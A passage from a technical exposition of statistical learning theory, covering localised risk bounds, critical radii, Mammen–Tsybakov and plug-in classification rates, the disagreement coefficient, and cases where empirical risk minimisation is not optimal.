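$$\mathcal E(\hat h)\ \text{of order}\ n^{-(\gamma+1)/(2\gamma+1)}.$$

For $n=1{,}000{,}000$ the orders are as follows.

| $\gamma$ | Exponent $(\gamma+1)/(2\gamma+1)$ | Error $s$ in the threshold | Excess risk |
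|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3/4 | 0.001 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 3/5 | 0.06 | 0.00025 |
| 4 | 5/9 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |

Without localisation the order is $n^{-1/2}=0.001$ in every row. When $\gamma$ is large, the labels are noisy over a wide region around 0, so the boundary is hard to locate from the sample, but mistakes there add little to the excess risk. The localised rate approaches $1/n$ as $\gamma$ tends to 0 and $n^{-1/2}$ as $\gamma$ grows.

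Koltchinskii also describes how to reach the same radius by repeatedly improving a crude bound. Every classifier has excess risk at most 1, so the bound over the whole class gives $\delta_1=U(1)$ for the ERM. The ERM therefore lies in $\mathcal F(\delta_1)$, and the bound for that smaller set gives $\delta_2=U(\delta_1)$, and so on. For $\gamma=1$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, with $U(\delta)$ simplified to $\delta^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, the successive bounds are 0.001, 0.00018, 0.00012 and 0.00010. The first is the bound without localisation, and most of the improvement comes from the second step. Each step adds $e^{-x}$ to the bound on the failure probability, but few steps are needed.

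With the full expression for $U$, including the previously neglected constants, and $x=7$, the critical radius at $\gamma=1$ and a million examples is 0.0052. Six shells cover the remaining classifiers, so the guarantee holds with probability above 99%. McDiarmid's inequality over the whole class gives 0.0072 at the same confidence. The proven improvement is therefore small at this sample size, although it grows with $n$.

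We can also estimate the actual excess risk. Near $t=0$, the empirical excess risk of $h_t$ behaves like the parabola $t^2/4$ plus Brownian noise with variance $|t|/(2n)$. The location of the minimum of this process follows a rescaled Chernoff distribution, whose variance gives an average excess risk of about $0.26\,n^{-2/3}$, or 0.000026 at a million examples. The localised proof gives the correct rate, but its bound is about 200 times too large.

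### Empirical and true excess risk agree above the critical radius

The shell argument contains more than a bound for the ERM, because it controls every classifier in every shell. The resulting theorem compares the true excess risk with its empirical counterpart for the whole class at once. The class need not contain $h^*$ here. Let $\mathcal E(h)=R(h)-R(h_{\mathcal F})$ be the excess risk over the class, and let

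$$\mathcal E_n(h)=R_n(h)-R_n(\hat h)$$

be the amount by which the training error of $h$ exceeds the smallest training error in the class.

We need a slightly larger bound $\tilde U(\delta)$, which covers the loss differences of all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal F(\delta)$, not only the differences from the best one. The $L_2$ diameter of $\mathcal F(\delta)$ then takes the place of its radius. Let $\delta^*$ now be the smallest number such that $\tilde U(\delta)\le\delta/4$ for every $\delta\ge\delta^*$. In its simplest form, the theorem of Koltchinskii, and of Giné and Koltchinskii, is that with high probability every classifier with $\mathcal E(h)>\delta^*$ satisfies

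$$\tfrac12\,\mathcal E(h)\le\mathcal E_n(h)\le\tfrac32\,\mathcal E(h).$$

The agreement is usually closer further from the best classifier, because the ratio differs from 1 by at most twice the largest value of $\tilde U(\delta')/\delta'$ over the shells further out.

The left inequality follows from comparing $h$ with $h_{\mathcal F}$. If $h$ lies in shell $j$, then

$$\mathcal E(h)=R_n(h)-R_n(h_{\mathcal F})+(P-P_n)(\ell_h-\ell_{h_{\mathcal F}})\le\mathcal E_n(h)+\tilde U(\delta_j).$$

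The last term is at most $\delta_j/4$, which is less than $\mathcal E(h)/2$. This direction limits how bad a classifier with low training error can be. It implies the bound for the ERM, whose empirical excess risk is zero. If any other training method stops at a classifier whose training error is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, that classifier's excess risk is at most the larger of $2\varepsilon$ and $\delta^*$.

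For the right inequality we compare $h$ with the ERM, which depends on the sample:

$$\mathcal E_n(h)=R(h)-R(\hat h)+(P_n-P)(\ell_h-\ell_{\hat h})\le\mathcal E(h)+\tilde U(\delta_j).$$

This step requires $\hat h$ to lie in $\mathcal F(\delta_j)$, which the left inequality has already established. It also requires the supremum over pairs, because we don't know in advance which classifier $\hat h$ will be. The result protects against the opposite error, in which a good classifier looks bad on the sample. We don't need this result to bound the risk of the ERM, but we do need it to estimate the critical radius from data.

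Together the two inequalities show that, for every $\delta\ge\delta^*$, every classifier with excess risk at most $\delta$ has empirical excess risk at most $3\delta/2$, and every classifier with empirical excess risk at most $\delta$ has excess risk at most $2\delta$. The set of classifiers that are nearly best on the sample is therefore a good substitute for the unknown set $\mathcal F(\delta)$.

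Below the critical radius we have only an upper bound, $\mathcal E_n(h)\le3\delta^*/2$ for every classifier with $\mathcal E(h)\le\delta^*$. The ratio $\mathcal E_n(h)/\mathcal E(h)$ can take any value. Its numerator is zero for the ERM, while for $h_{\mathcal F}$ its denominator is zero and its numerator is usually positive. In the threshold example with $\gamma=1$ and a million examples, the threshold at 0.001 has an excess risk of $2.5\times10^{-7}$, but the difference between its training error and that of $h^*$ has a standard deviation of $2.2\times10^{-5}$, so either classifier is about equally likely to have the lower training error. At 0.1 the excess risk is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.00022, so $h^*$ almost certainly has the lower training error.

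The theorem also concerns only differences in risk. It does not bound a classifier's generalisation gap, because any fluctuation common to the training errors of all nearly best classifiers cancels in $\mathcal E_n$.

For a very rich class, the critical radius can be too large to be useful. For example, the class of finite unions of intervals contains the perverse classifier from the first section, which has zero empirical excess risk but a true excess risk close to 0.8, so the theorem's conclusion cannot hold for any $\delta^*$ below that value.

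Suppose that the diameter of $\mathcal F(\delta)$ tends to zero with $\delta$, which is natural when there is only one best classifier. Suppose also that the class is Donsker, meaning that its empirical process, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, converges to a Gaussian process with continuous paths. A convergent uniform entropy integral guarantees this. Koltchinskii shows that the excess risk of the ERM is then of smaller order than $n^{-1/2}$. Such rates had surprised researchers in noisy classification a few years earlier, but they are typical for these classes. The rate depends on how quickly the diameter shrinks.

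When several very different classifiers are equally good, the diameter does not shrink and the critical radius is at least of order $n^{-1/2}$. This radius can be far larger than the actual excess risk, as a variant of one of Koltchinskii's examples shows. Let the input consist of 100 independent fair coin tosses, let the label always be 0, and let the $j$th classifier output the result of the $j$th toss. Each classifier has risk 1/2, so the ERM always has zero excess risk over the class. With 10,000 examples, however, the 100 training errors spread over a range of about 0.025, so some classifiers look clearly worse than others despite having the same risk.

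Koltchinskii corrects the bound for the ERM by replacing the diameter with the distance from a member of $\mathcal F(\delta)$ to the nearest best classifier. In the coin example, the corrected radius is of order $1/n$. Only the left inequality of the ratio theorem still holds after this change, because the right one is false in the coin example at that scale.

### Sub-root functions and radii computed from data

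The inequality $U(\delta)\le\delta/2$ is easy to solve when $U$ is sub-root. Bartlett and colleagues use this term for a non-negative, non-decreasing function $\psi$ for which $\psi(r)/\sqrt r$ never increases. Unless it is identically zero, such a function has exactly one positive fixed point $r^*$, and for $r>0$, $\psi(r)\le r$ exactly when $r\ge r^*$. The local bounds for thresholds, $\sqrt{r/n}$, and for polynomial entropy, $r^{(1-\rho)/2}/\sqrt n$, are both sub-root.

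The local Rademacher complexity may not be sub-root, because it can jump when the radius becomes large enough to admit new functions. Bartlett and colleagues therefore enlarge the class to its star-shaped hull, which contains $\alpha g$ for every function $g$ in the class and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Let $r_1 < r_2$. If a function in the hull has second moment at most $r_2$, multiplying it by $\sqrt{r_1/r_2}$ gives another function in the hull with second moment at most $r_1$. The complexity at $r_1$ is therefore at least $\sqrt{r_1/r_2}$ times the complexity at $r_2$, which is the sub-root property. Comparing covering numbers shows that the hull is usually not much larger than the class.

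Their main theorem assumes a linear variance condition, $Pg^2\le B\,Pg$, for all functions in the class. Loss differences satisfy it with $B=1/m$ under Massart's condition. Let $\psi(r)$ be at least $B$ times the Rademacher complexity of the functions in the hull with second moment at most $r$. For loss differences with values in $[-1,1]$, a special case of the theorem is that, with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$, every member satisfies

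$$Pg\le2P_ng+\frac{12\,r^*}{B}+\frac{(22+10B)\,x}{n}.$$

For the ERM the first term on the right is at most zero, so the bound is of order $r^*/B + x/n$. The factor of 2 in front of $P_ng$ corresponds to the left inequality of the ratio theorem. The proof divides each function whose second moment exceeds $r$ by a weight proportional to that moment, instead of using shells. This brings every function into the small neighbourhood, so one application of the concentration inequality is enough. Bartlett and colleagues also prove a version for any sub-root bound on the complexity of the class without its hull, but its leading constant is 704, compared with 6 for the hull version.

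The radius $r^*$ depends on the unknown distribution. To compute a substitute, Bartlett and colleagues keep the sample fixed, average only over the random signs, and replace the condition $Pg^2\le r$ by $P_ng^2\le2r$. With suitable constants and a small added term, the fixed point $\hat r^*$ of the new function is, with high probability, at least $r^*$ and at most a constant times $r^*$. They did not try to optimise that constant, which is 3,969 when $B\le10$. Once we can evaluate the function, we can find its fixed point by applying it repeatedly, which converges very quickly. If the fixed point is 0.0001 and we start from 1, ten steps bring us within 1% of it.

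Excess risk is also harder to bound because the loss difference $g_h$ contains the unknown best classifier. Bartlett and colleagues solve this problem by centring the neighbourhood at the ERM. Their theorem requires a convex class and a loss for which the squared distance to the best function is at most a constant multiple of the excess risk. Squared loss on a bounded convex class meets these conditions, but the theorem does not cover a class of classifiers with values 0 and 1, because such a class is not convex.

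For the 0-1 loss they apply the theorem to the losses themselves, which are non-negative and satisfy the variance condition automatically. The bound computed from data then has the form

$$R(\hat h)\le L^*+C\big(\sqrt{L^*\hat r^*}+\hat r^*\big),$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest risk in the class. It gives a fast rate when $L^*$ is close to zero, but with noisy labels $L^*$ stays positive. For a VC class the rate is then only of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$. Bartlett and colleagues show that an upper bound on the local complexity follows from repeatedly minimising a weighted number of classification errors with random signs, so it is about as hard to compute as the ERM.

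Koltchinskii's data-dependent radius covers the excess risk for the 0-1 loss. Its construction replaces $\mathcal F(\delta)$ with the classifiers whose training error is within a multiple of $\delta$ of the minimum, the diameter with its value on the sample, and the expected supremum with the supremum of signed averages. Both directions of the ratio theorem justify the first replacement. The resulting radius lies, with high probability, between two theoretical radii that are often of the same order, and it requires no knowledge of the noise exponent. It is hard to compute, however, because it requires maximising over all nearly optimal classifiers.

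### Uniform localised convergence

The fixed-point theorems condense a whole function $\psi$ into one number $r^*$, and this loses information. Xu and Zeevi, in *Towards Problem-dependent Optimal Learning Rates*, keep the function. Let $T(g)$ be any measure of the size of $g$, such as its second moment, with values between 0 and $T_{\max}$. Suppose that for each fixed radius $r$, with probability at least $1-\beta$,

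$$\sup_{g:\,T(g)\le r}(P-P_n)g\le\psi(r;\beta),$$

where $\psi$ is non-decreasing in $r$. Their proposition turns this family of separate statements into a single one. For any smallest radius $r_0$, with probability at least $1-\beta$, every $g$ with $T(g)>r_0$ satisfies

$$(P-P_n)g\le\psi\Big(2T(g);\ \frac{\beta}{\log_2(2T_{\max}/r_0)}\Big).$$

The proof is a simple shell argument. We apply the assumption at the radii $2r_0,4r_0,8r_0,\dots$ and combine the statements with a union bound. If $T(g)>r_0$, the smallest of these radii that is at least $T(g)$ is at most $2T(g)$. Bounds of this type depend logarithmically on the failure probability, so dividing $\beta$ by the number of shells adds only a term of order $\log\log n$.

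Unlike the older method, this proposition needs neither a sub-root function nor a variance condition. Xu and Zeevi show that the older method's bound is never better, even under its own assumptions. In their comparison, the older method amounts to replacing $\psi(r)$ by $\sqrt{r\,r^*}$ for $r$ above $r^*$. The two expressions are equal when $\psi$ is proportional to $\sqrt r$, as for thresholds, and differ when $\psi$ grows more slowly, as it does for rich classes.

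Suppose $n=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\psi(r)=r^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, which is the form $\psi$ takes when the entropy exponent is $\rho=1/2$. The fixed point is then $r^*=0.0001$. At $r=0.1$, $\psi(r)$ is 0.00056 and $\sqrt{r\,r^*}$ is 0.0032, almost six times as large.

The difference affects the rate when no noise condition is available. For losses between 0 and 1, the older method bounds the excess risk of the ERM by a quantity of order $\sqrt{L^*r^*}$ when $L^*$ exceeds $r^*$. In the example this is $n^{-1/3}$ for fixed $L^*$, slower than the $n^{-1/2}$ that the entropy integral gives over the whole class, without localisation. Xu and Zeevi's bound has order $\psi(L^*)$, which keeps the rate $n^{-1/2}$ and still improves as $L^*$ decreases. They also replace $L^*$ by a smaller quantity, obtained by subtracting from the loss on each example the lowest loss that any member of the class attains on it.

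The problem can be favourable not only when $L^*$ is small but also when the best predictor has a large loss that hardly varies, though the ERM may fail to benefit from this. Xu and Zeevi recall an example where the best predictor's loss has variance zero and the best possible rate is at least as fast as $\log n/n$, yet the ERM converges more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$. For such problems they propose splitting the sample in two, estimating the lowest risk on one half and, on the other half, minimising the empirical risk plus a penalty. The penalty is $\psi$ evaluated at a multiple of the average squared difference between the loss and the estimated lowest risk. The resulting excess risk is of order $\psi(V^*)$ or $r^*$, whichever is larger, where $V^*$ is the variance of the best predictor's loss.

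### A formal proof in Lean

The Lean 4 library of Zhang and colleagues, which contains Dudley's theorem, also contains a localised risk bound with a critical radius. The setting is least-squares regression at fixed inputs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Since the noise is Gaussian, a concentration inequality for Lipschitz functions of Gaussian variables takes the place of Bousquet's. The class of differences from the true function must be star-shaped. The local complexity $\mathcal G_n(\delta)$ is the expected largest correlation between Gaussian noise and those differences that have empirical $L_2$ norm at most $\delta$, and the critical radius $\delta_*$ is the smallest positive solution of

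$$\frac{\mathcal G_n(\delta)}{\delta}\le\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}.$$

Here $\delta$ is a distance, not an excess risk, so the mean squared error is of order $\delta_*^2$. For linear regression with a design matrix of rank $k$, Zhang and colleagues derive an error of order $\sigma^2k/n$ from the general theorem. An earlier Lean development by Sonoda and colleagues used McDiarmid's inequality over the entire class, which cannot give such fast rates.

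The library has about 30,000 lines and took about 500 hours of supervised work. The proof checker checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. In three cases the AI agent kept trying to prove false statements, and a person found the error by constructing a counterexample. Extending the library to the 0-1 loss would require a formal proof of Bousquet's inequality or another variance-dependent concentration bound.

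## Convergence rates for classification and where empirical risk minimisation is not optimal

The critical radius gives an explicit rate once we know how rich the class is and how noisy the labels are. Unless stated otherwise, the class in this section contains the Bayes classifier $h^*$ and has entropy exponent $\rho$, and the noise exponent is $q$.

### Balancing entropy against noise

Take $\rho<1$. A classifier with excess risk at most $\delta$ disagrees with $h^*$ with probability at most of order $\delta^{q/(q+1)}$. Among classifiers that disagree with $h^*$ with probability at most $r$, the fluctuation is of order $r^{(1-\rho)/2}/\sqrt n$. The critical radius is where $\delta$ equals the fluctuation:

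$$\delta=n^{-1/2}\,\delta^{\frac{q(1-\rho)}{2(q+1)}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta=n^{-\frac{1+q}{2+q+\rho q}}.$$

This is the Mammen–Tsybakov rate. Mammen and Tsybakov introduced the noise condition in the related problem of discriminant analysis, and Tsybakov later proved the rate for ERM under a bracketing-entropy condition. *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) also derives it, from a general theorem with a single fixed-point equation. If $h^*$ lies outside the class, the theorem's bound has an extra term equal to twice the approximation error.

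For example, suppose the inputs lie in the plane and the decision boundary is a curve with two bounded derivatives, so $\rho=1/2$. If also $q=1$, the fluctuation is $\delta^{1/8}/\sqrt n$ and the rate is $n^{-4/7}$. At a million examples that is 0.00037, against 0.001 for $n^{-1/2}$. The exponents for other cases are:

| Noise exponent $q$ | $\rho$ close to 0 | $\rho=1/2$ | $\rho$ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
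| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 4/7 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 8/13 | 1/2 |
| $\infty$ (Massart) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A fast rate needs both a small class and favourable noise. With $\rho$ near 1, even Massart noise gains almost nothing.

### Why no method does better

A construction with small bumps shows that the exponent is the best possible. It adds bumps of height $\varepsilon$ to a flat boundary. If the boundary must have smoothness $s$, a bump of that height has to be about $\varepsilon^{1/s}$ wide, so about $\varepsilon^{-(D-1)/s}=\varepsilon^{-\rho}$ of them fit side by side. For each bump, the learner has to determine whether $h^*$ predicts 1 there.

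Let the labels be certain outside the bumps, and let $|2\eta-1|=t$ inside them. The bumps have total probability of about $\varepsilon$, so Tsybakov's condition allows this if $\varepsilon$ is of order $t^q$. Settling one bump amounts to telling a coin with bias $(1+t)/2$ from one with bias $(1-t)/2$, which takes about $1/t^2$ tosses. A bump receives about $n\varepsilon^{1+\rho}$ sample points. If we choose $\varepsilon$ to make these two numbers equal, then

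$$n\,\varepsilon^{1+\rho}=\varepsilon^{-2/q},\qquad \varepsilon=n^{-\frac{q}{2+q+\rho q}},$$

and every method gets a constant fraction of the bumps wrong. The cost is of order $t\varepsilon=\varepsilon^{(1+q)/q}$, which is the Mammen–Tsybakov rate again.

At $n=1{,}000{,}000$, $q=1$ and $\rho=1/2$, both $\varepsilon$ and $t$ are about 0.019. There are seven bumps with about 2,700 points each, and the labels in each bump are tosses of a coin with bias 0.51 or 0.49.

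For Massart noise, Massart and Nédélec prove matching bounds that also give the dependence on $m$, the lower bound on $|2\eta-1|$ (they call it $h$). When the covering and bracketing entropies are both of order $\varepsilon^{-\rho}$ with $\rho<1$, the best possible excess risk is of order $(n\,m^{1-\rho})^{-1/(1+\rho)}$ or $n^{-1/2}$, whichever is smaller. The lower bound has an additional factor that tends to 0 as $m$ approaches 1.

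### VC classes and the extra logarithm

For a class of VC dimension $d$ under Massart noise, excess risk $\delta$ allows disagreement of at most $\delta/m$, and the fluctuation is of order $\sqrt{d(\delta/m)\log(m/\delta)/n}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives $\delta=(d/(nm))\log(m/\delta)$. Since $\delta$ is roughly $d/(nm)$, the logarithm is about $\log(nm^2/d)$. Massart and Nédélec's bound for the ERM is therefore of order

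$$\frac{d}{nm}\Big(1+\log\frac{nm^2}{d}\Big)\quad\text{if } m>\sqrt{d/n},$$

and of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ otherwise. With $d=3$ and $n=10{,}000$, the leading term $(d/(nm))\log(nm^2/d)$ is 0.0029 at $m=0.8$ and 0.0105 at $m=0.1$. Below $m=0.017$ the noise condition no longer helps, and the bound stays at 0.017.

Bounds based on the lowest risk $L^*$ are fast only when $L^*$ is close to zero. If $\eta$ takes only the values 0.25 and 0.75, then $L^*=1/4$, but Massart and Nédélec's bound still decreases like $1/n$ up to the logarithm. Fast rates require one label to be clearly more likely than the other, but it need not be nearly certain.

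Massart and Nédélec also prove that no method can improve on the order $d/(nm)$ on any class with $d\ge2$. Whether the logarithm is needed depends on the class. If the class contains all labellings of $d$ fixed points, the ERM takes a majority vote at each point and the logarithm disappears.

Now let the inputs be $N$ equally likely points, with $N$ much larger than $d$, and let the class contain every classifier that predicts 1 on at most $d$ of them. Let $h^*$ predict 0 everywhere. A given point receives about $n/N$ labels, and the majority of them are wrong with probability roughly $e^{-nm^2/(2N)}$. This probability may be tiny, but with $N$ points some majorities will be wrong if $nm^2/(2N)$ is below $\log N$, hence if $N$ is about $nm^2/(2\log N)$. Predicting 1 at such a point adds $m/N\approx 2\log N/(nm)$ to the excess risk, and the ERM can do this at $d$ points.

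Massart and Nédélec show that under such conditions no method can avoid this logarithm, up to a factor $1-m$ that they could not remove. Their result covers half-spaces in two or more dimensions. In the plane, for instance, a line can separate any one of finitely many points on a circle from the rest.

### The disagreement coefficient

The logarithm therefore reflects how many places there are for small errors. The capacity function, which Giné and Koltchinskii took from earlier work by Alexander, measures this. Researchers in active learning, where the algorithm chooses which labels to request, arrived at the same quantity independently and named it the disagreement coefficient. Let $\mathcal F_r$ be the set of classifiers that disagree with $h^*$ with probability at most $r$. Then

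$$\tau(\varepsilon)=\max\Big(1,\ \sup_{r\ge\varepsilon}\frac{P(\text{some member of }\mathcal F_r\text{ disagrees with }h^*\text{ at }X)}{r}\Big).$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess risk of the ERM is at most a constant times

$$\frac{d}{nm}\log\tau\Big(\frac{d}{nm^2}\Big)+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{nm}.$$

Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke (2016), in *Localization of VC Classes*, state the bound in this form. (The logarithm here is never less than 1.)

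Let $X$ be uniform on a circle and classify with half-planes, so that each classifier predicts 1 on an arc. Suppose first that $h^*$ predicts 1 on exactly half of the circle. Classifiers that differ from $h^*$ with probability $r$ have slightly different endpoints, and together they disagree with $h^*$ only within $r$ of its two endpoints. This region has probability $4r$, so $\tau=4$.

If instead $h^*$ predicts 0 on the whole circle, arcs of probability $r$ can lie anywhere and together cover the circle, so $\tau(\varepsilon)=1/\varepsilon$. With $d=3$, $n=10{,}000$ and $m=0.8$, $\log\tau$ is 1.4 in the first case and 7.7 in the second, although the class, input distribution and noise level are the same.

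The worst value of $\tau(\varepsilon)$ over all distributions and all choices of $h^*$ is the smaller of $1/\varepsilon$ and the star number. The star number is the size of the largest set of points for which some classifier in the class can have its prediction changed at any one point, and at no other point in the set, by switching to another member of the class. It is 2 for thresholds and infinite for half-planes.

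Kontorovich and Larsen, in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, study labels without noise. If the boundary must pass through the origin of the plane, every half-plane that fits the sample has error at most $\ln(2/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Rotating the true boundary in each direction produces a nested family of wedges where the rotated and true half-planes disagree. If some half-plane with error above $\varepsilon$ fits the sample, then one of two fixed wedges, each of probability at least $\varepsilon$, contains no sample points, which has probability at most $2(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If the boundary need not pass through the origin, in any dimension $D\ge2$ there are distributions for which, with constant probability, some half-space fits the sample perfectly and still has error of order $D\log(n/D)/n$.

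### Local empirical entropy

The VC dimension and the star number together do not determine the rate. Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke compare two classes on the same $s$ points, both with VC dimension $d$ and star number $s$. One contains every classifier that predicts 1 on at most $d$ points. The other contains only those that predict 1 on at most one point outside the first $d-1$. Without noise, the ERM's error is of order $d\log(\min(s,n)/d)/n$ in the larger class and $(d+\log\min(s,n))/n$ in the smaller one. For $d=10$, $s=1{,}000{,}000$ and $n=10{,}000$, these expressions equal 0.0069 and 0.0019.

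To fix this, they measure entropy on the sample and only near one classifier. Fix $n$ points, a classifier $f$ and a radius $\varepsilon$. Among the classifiers that differ from $f$ on at most $\varepsilon/m$ points, count how many one can choose so that any two differ on more than $\varepsilon/2$ points. Let $M(\gamma)$ be the largest such count over all choices of the points, $f$ and $\varepsilon\ge\gamma$. The fixed point $\gamma^*$ is the largest integer $\gamma$ with $m\gamma\le\log M(\gamma)$. When $m>\sqrt{d/n}$, the expected excess risk of the ERM is at most a constant times $\gamma^*/n$.

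For thresholds, $\gamma^*$ is of order $\log(1/m)/m$ and does not grow with $n$. For half-spaces it is at least of order $(d/m)\log(nm^2/d)$.

Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke also prove a lower bound that holds for every learning method, in terms of nearly the same quantity. The two bounds agree up to constants if $m$ is bounded away from 0 and 1 and the class satisfies a regularity condition on its local entropies. ERM is therefore essentially optimal under moderate Massart noise, and no method can avoid the logarithm for half-spaces.

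Without noise, empirical risk minimisation is not always optimal. Methods that take a majority vote among several classifiers can achieve an excess risk of order $d/n$ for every VC class, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $n$ is the sample size, while the excess risk of empirical risk minimisation can be larger by a logarithmic factor.

### Tsybakov noise without the logarithm

Under Tsybakov noise with finite $q$, the standard bound for the ERM on a VC class is of order $\big((d/n)\log(n/d)\big)^{(1+q)/(2+q)}$, but the best lower bound had no logarithm. In 2026, Hanneke and colleagues closed this gap with an algorithm that attains $(d/n)^{(1+q)/(2+q)}$ up to a constant that depends on the noise parameters.

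The earlier example with many points suggests why the logarithm can go. Inputs with $|2\eta-1|$ near $t$ have total probability of at most order $t^q$, so very noisy inputs leave few places for error. A point there can have a wrong majority if its probability is about $\log N/(nt^2)$, where $N$ is the number of such points, and $N$ is then about $nt^{2+q}$ apart from logarithms. Put $t=A\,n^{-1/(2+q)}$. The cost of a wrong point is

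$$t\cdot\frac{\log N}{nt^2}=\frac{\log N}{nt}\approx\frac{(2+q)\log A}{A}\;n^{-\frac{1+q}{2+q}}.$$

As the noise gets milder and $A$ grows, the logarithm increases, but the factor $1/A$ more than offsets this. Under Massart noise, $t$ cannot fall below the constant $m$. The errors that add most to the excess risk then occur at $t=m$, where $N$ is very large and the logarithm remains.

Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm divides the input space by noise level without knowing $\eta$. It starts with the whole space and goes through about $\log\log(n/d)$ rounds, as follows:

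1. On the current region, keep only the classifiers whose training error is close to the minimum.
2. Look for two of these that disagree on many sample points. Both are nearly best, so the labels where they disagree must be very noisy. Move that part of the input space into the next region, and repeat until no such pair is left.
3. In what remains of the current region, the surviving classifiers nearly agree, so ERM works well there.

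After the last round, the algorithm returns a single member of the class that is nearly best on every region. The algorithm needs the noise parameters as inputs, and step 2 requires a search over pairs of classifiers, so the result is about sample size and does not provide a practical method.

At $q=1$, the lemma that counts the examples also assumes a very large sample, with $n$ at least of order $12^{24}(d+\log(1/\delta))$, where $12^{24}$ is about $10^{26}$. The constant in the rate must grow without limit as $q\to\infty$, because the logarithm is unavoidable for half-spaces under Massart noise. The result does not prove that plain ERM is slower, since the logarithm in ERM's guarantee is part of an upper bound.

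### Smooth boundaries or smooth probabilities

All these rates require assumptions about the shape of the decision region but, apart from the noise condition, none about how $\eta$ behaves away from the level 1/2. The other approach is to assume that $\eta$ itself is smooth. A plug-in classifier estimates $\eta$ by some $\hat\eta$ and predicts 1 where $\hat\eta\ge1/2$.

If $|\hat\eta-\eta|\le e$ everywhere, the plug-in classifier can contradict $h^*$ only where $|2\eta-1|\le2e$. Its excess risk is then at most

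$$2e\,P(|2\eta(X)-1|\le2e)\le C(2e)^{1+q}.$$

For $\eta$ with Hölder smoothness $\beta$ and $D$ inputs, the best error in estimating $\eta$ at a point is of order $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+D)}$. This suggests the rate

$$n^{-\frac{\beta(1+q)}{2\beta+D}},$$

which Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, proved for inputs whose density is bounded above and below on its support. Requiring a small error everywhere at once would add a logarithmic factor. They avoid it by bounding the probability of a large error separately at each point.

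A version of the bump argument explains why the matching lower bound assumes $\beta q\le D$. Divide the space into cubes of side $r$ and let $\eta$ deviate from 1/2 by about $r^\beta$ in some of them, upwards or downwards. A cube receives about $nr^D$ points, and the learner needs about $r^{-2\beta}$ points to find the direction of the deviation, so it fails when $r=n^{-1/(2\beta+D)}$. The noise condition limits the total probability of these cubes to about $r^{\beta q}$. Each cube has probability about $r^D$, so this limit allows at least one cube only if $\beta q\le D$. The excess risk is then of order $r^\beta\cdot r^{\beta q}$, as in the upper bound.

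The plug-in rate is faster than $n^{-1/2}$ if $\beta q>D/2$ and faster than $1/n$ if $\beta(q-1)>D$. Audibert and Tsybakov thereby refuted two conjectures, that fast rates cannot be faster than $1/n$ and that plug-in classifiers generally converge more slowly than ERM. But problems with rates faster than $1/n$ are unusual. If $\eta$ crosses 1/2 inside the support, then $q\min(\beta,1)\le1$, which rules out $\beta(q-1)>D$.

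When $D=2$, $q=1$, and both $\eta$ and the boundary have smoothness 2, the plug-in rate is $n^{-2/3}$ and the Mammen–Tsybakov rate is $n^{-4/7}$, or 0.0001 against 0.00037 at a million examples. This does not show that plug-in classifiers are better, because the plug-in theorem requires $\eta$ to be smooth, which excludes the worst cases behind the slower rate. In the bump construction, $\eta$ jumps at the edge of every bump.

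If instead $\eta$ jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 across a boundary with two derivatives, the ERM converges at the rate $n^{-2/3}$. The plug-in theorem does not apply because $\eta$ has no positive smoothness. Each rate is the best possible for its own set of distributions, and neither set contains the other.

### Regression with a divergent entropy integral

The ERM has the optimal exponent in the cases covered so far, at least when $\rho<1$. In regression with squared loss, the corresponding condition is that the $L_2$ entropy exponent $p$ is below 2. The mean squared error of the ERM is then of order $n^{-2/(2+p)}$, which is the optimal rate. Above $p=2$ the optimal rate is still $n^{-2/(2+p)}$, but the entropy integral gives only $n^{-1/p}$ for the ERM. For $p=4$ and a million examples, the two rates are 0.01 and about 0.03.

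Birgé and Massart (1993), in *Rates of convergence for minimum contrast estimators*, constructed a class on which the ERM converges at a slower rate than the optimum, so the gap is not always a defect of the proof.

A simpler construction shows how this can happen. Let $X$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let the true function be zero, so that $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of $X$. The class contains the zero function and, for every $a$ between 0 and 1, all functions that equal $a+a^2$ or $a-a^2$ on each of about $a^{-2p}$ equal cells. At radius $\varepsilon$ we can ignore the pattern of any function with $a^2<\varepsilon$. The other functions have at most about $\varepsilon^{-p}$ cells, so the entropy is of order $\varepsilon^{-p}$.

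If there are many more cells than sample points, some function in the class equals $a+a^2$ wherever $Y=1$ and $a-a^2$ wherever $Y=-1$. Its average squared error on the sample is about $1-a^2+a^4$, lower than the true function's error of 1. The ERM therefore selects a large $a$, up to the point where there are too few cells to fit the noise, which happens when $a^{-2p}$ is of order $n$. Its true mean squared error is then about $a^2$, of order $n^{-1/p}$.

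Empirical risk minimisation attains the optimal rate when it is restricted to a coarser class. Minimising the empirical risk over the centres of a cover of radius $\varepsilon$ gives an error of order $\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon^{-p}/n$, and setting $\varepsilon=n^{-1/(2+p)}$ gives the optimal rate $n^{-2/(2+p)}$. The patterns in this cover have far fewer cells than there are sample points.

*On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Kur, Putterman and Rakhlin, 2023) splits the ERM's squared error into variance and squared bias. Under mild assumptions the variance never exceeds the optimal rate, so any suboptimality comes from bias. In the example above, the shift by $a$ is the same for almost every sample, so it is pure bias. Only the pattern of $\pm a^2$ varies, and its square has order $n^{-2/p}$, below the optimal rate.

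### Why sets behave better

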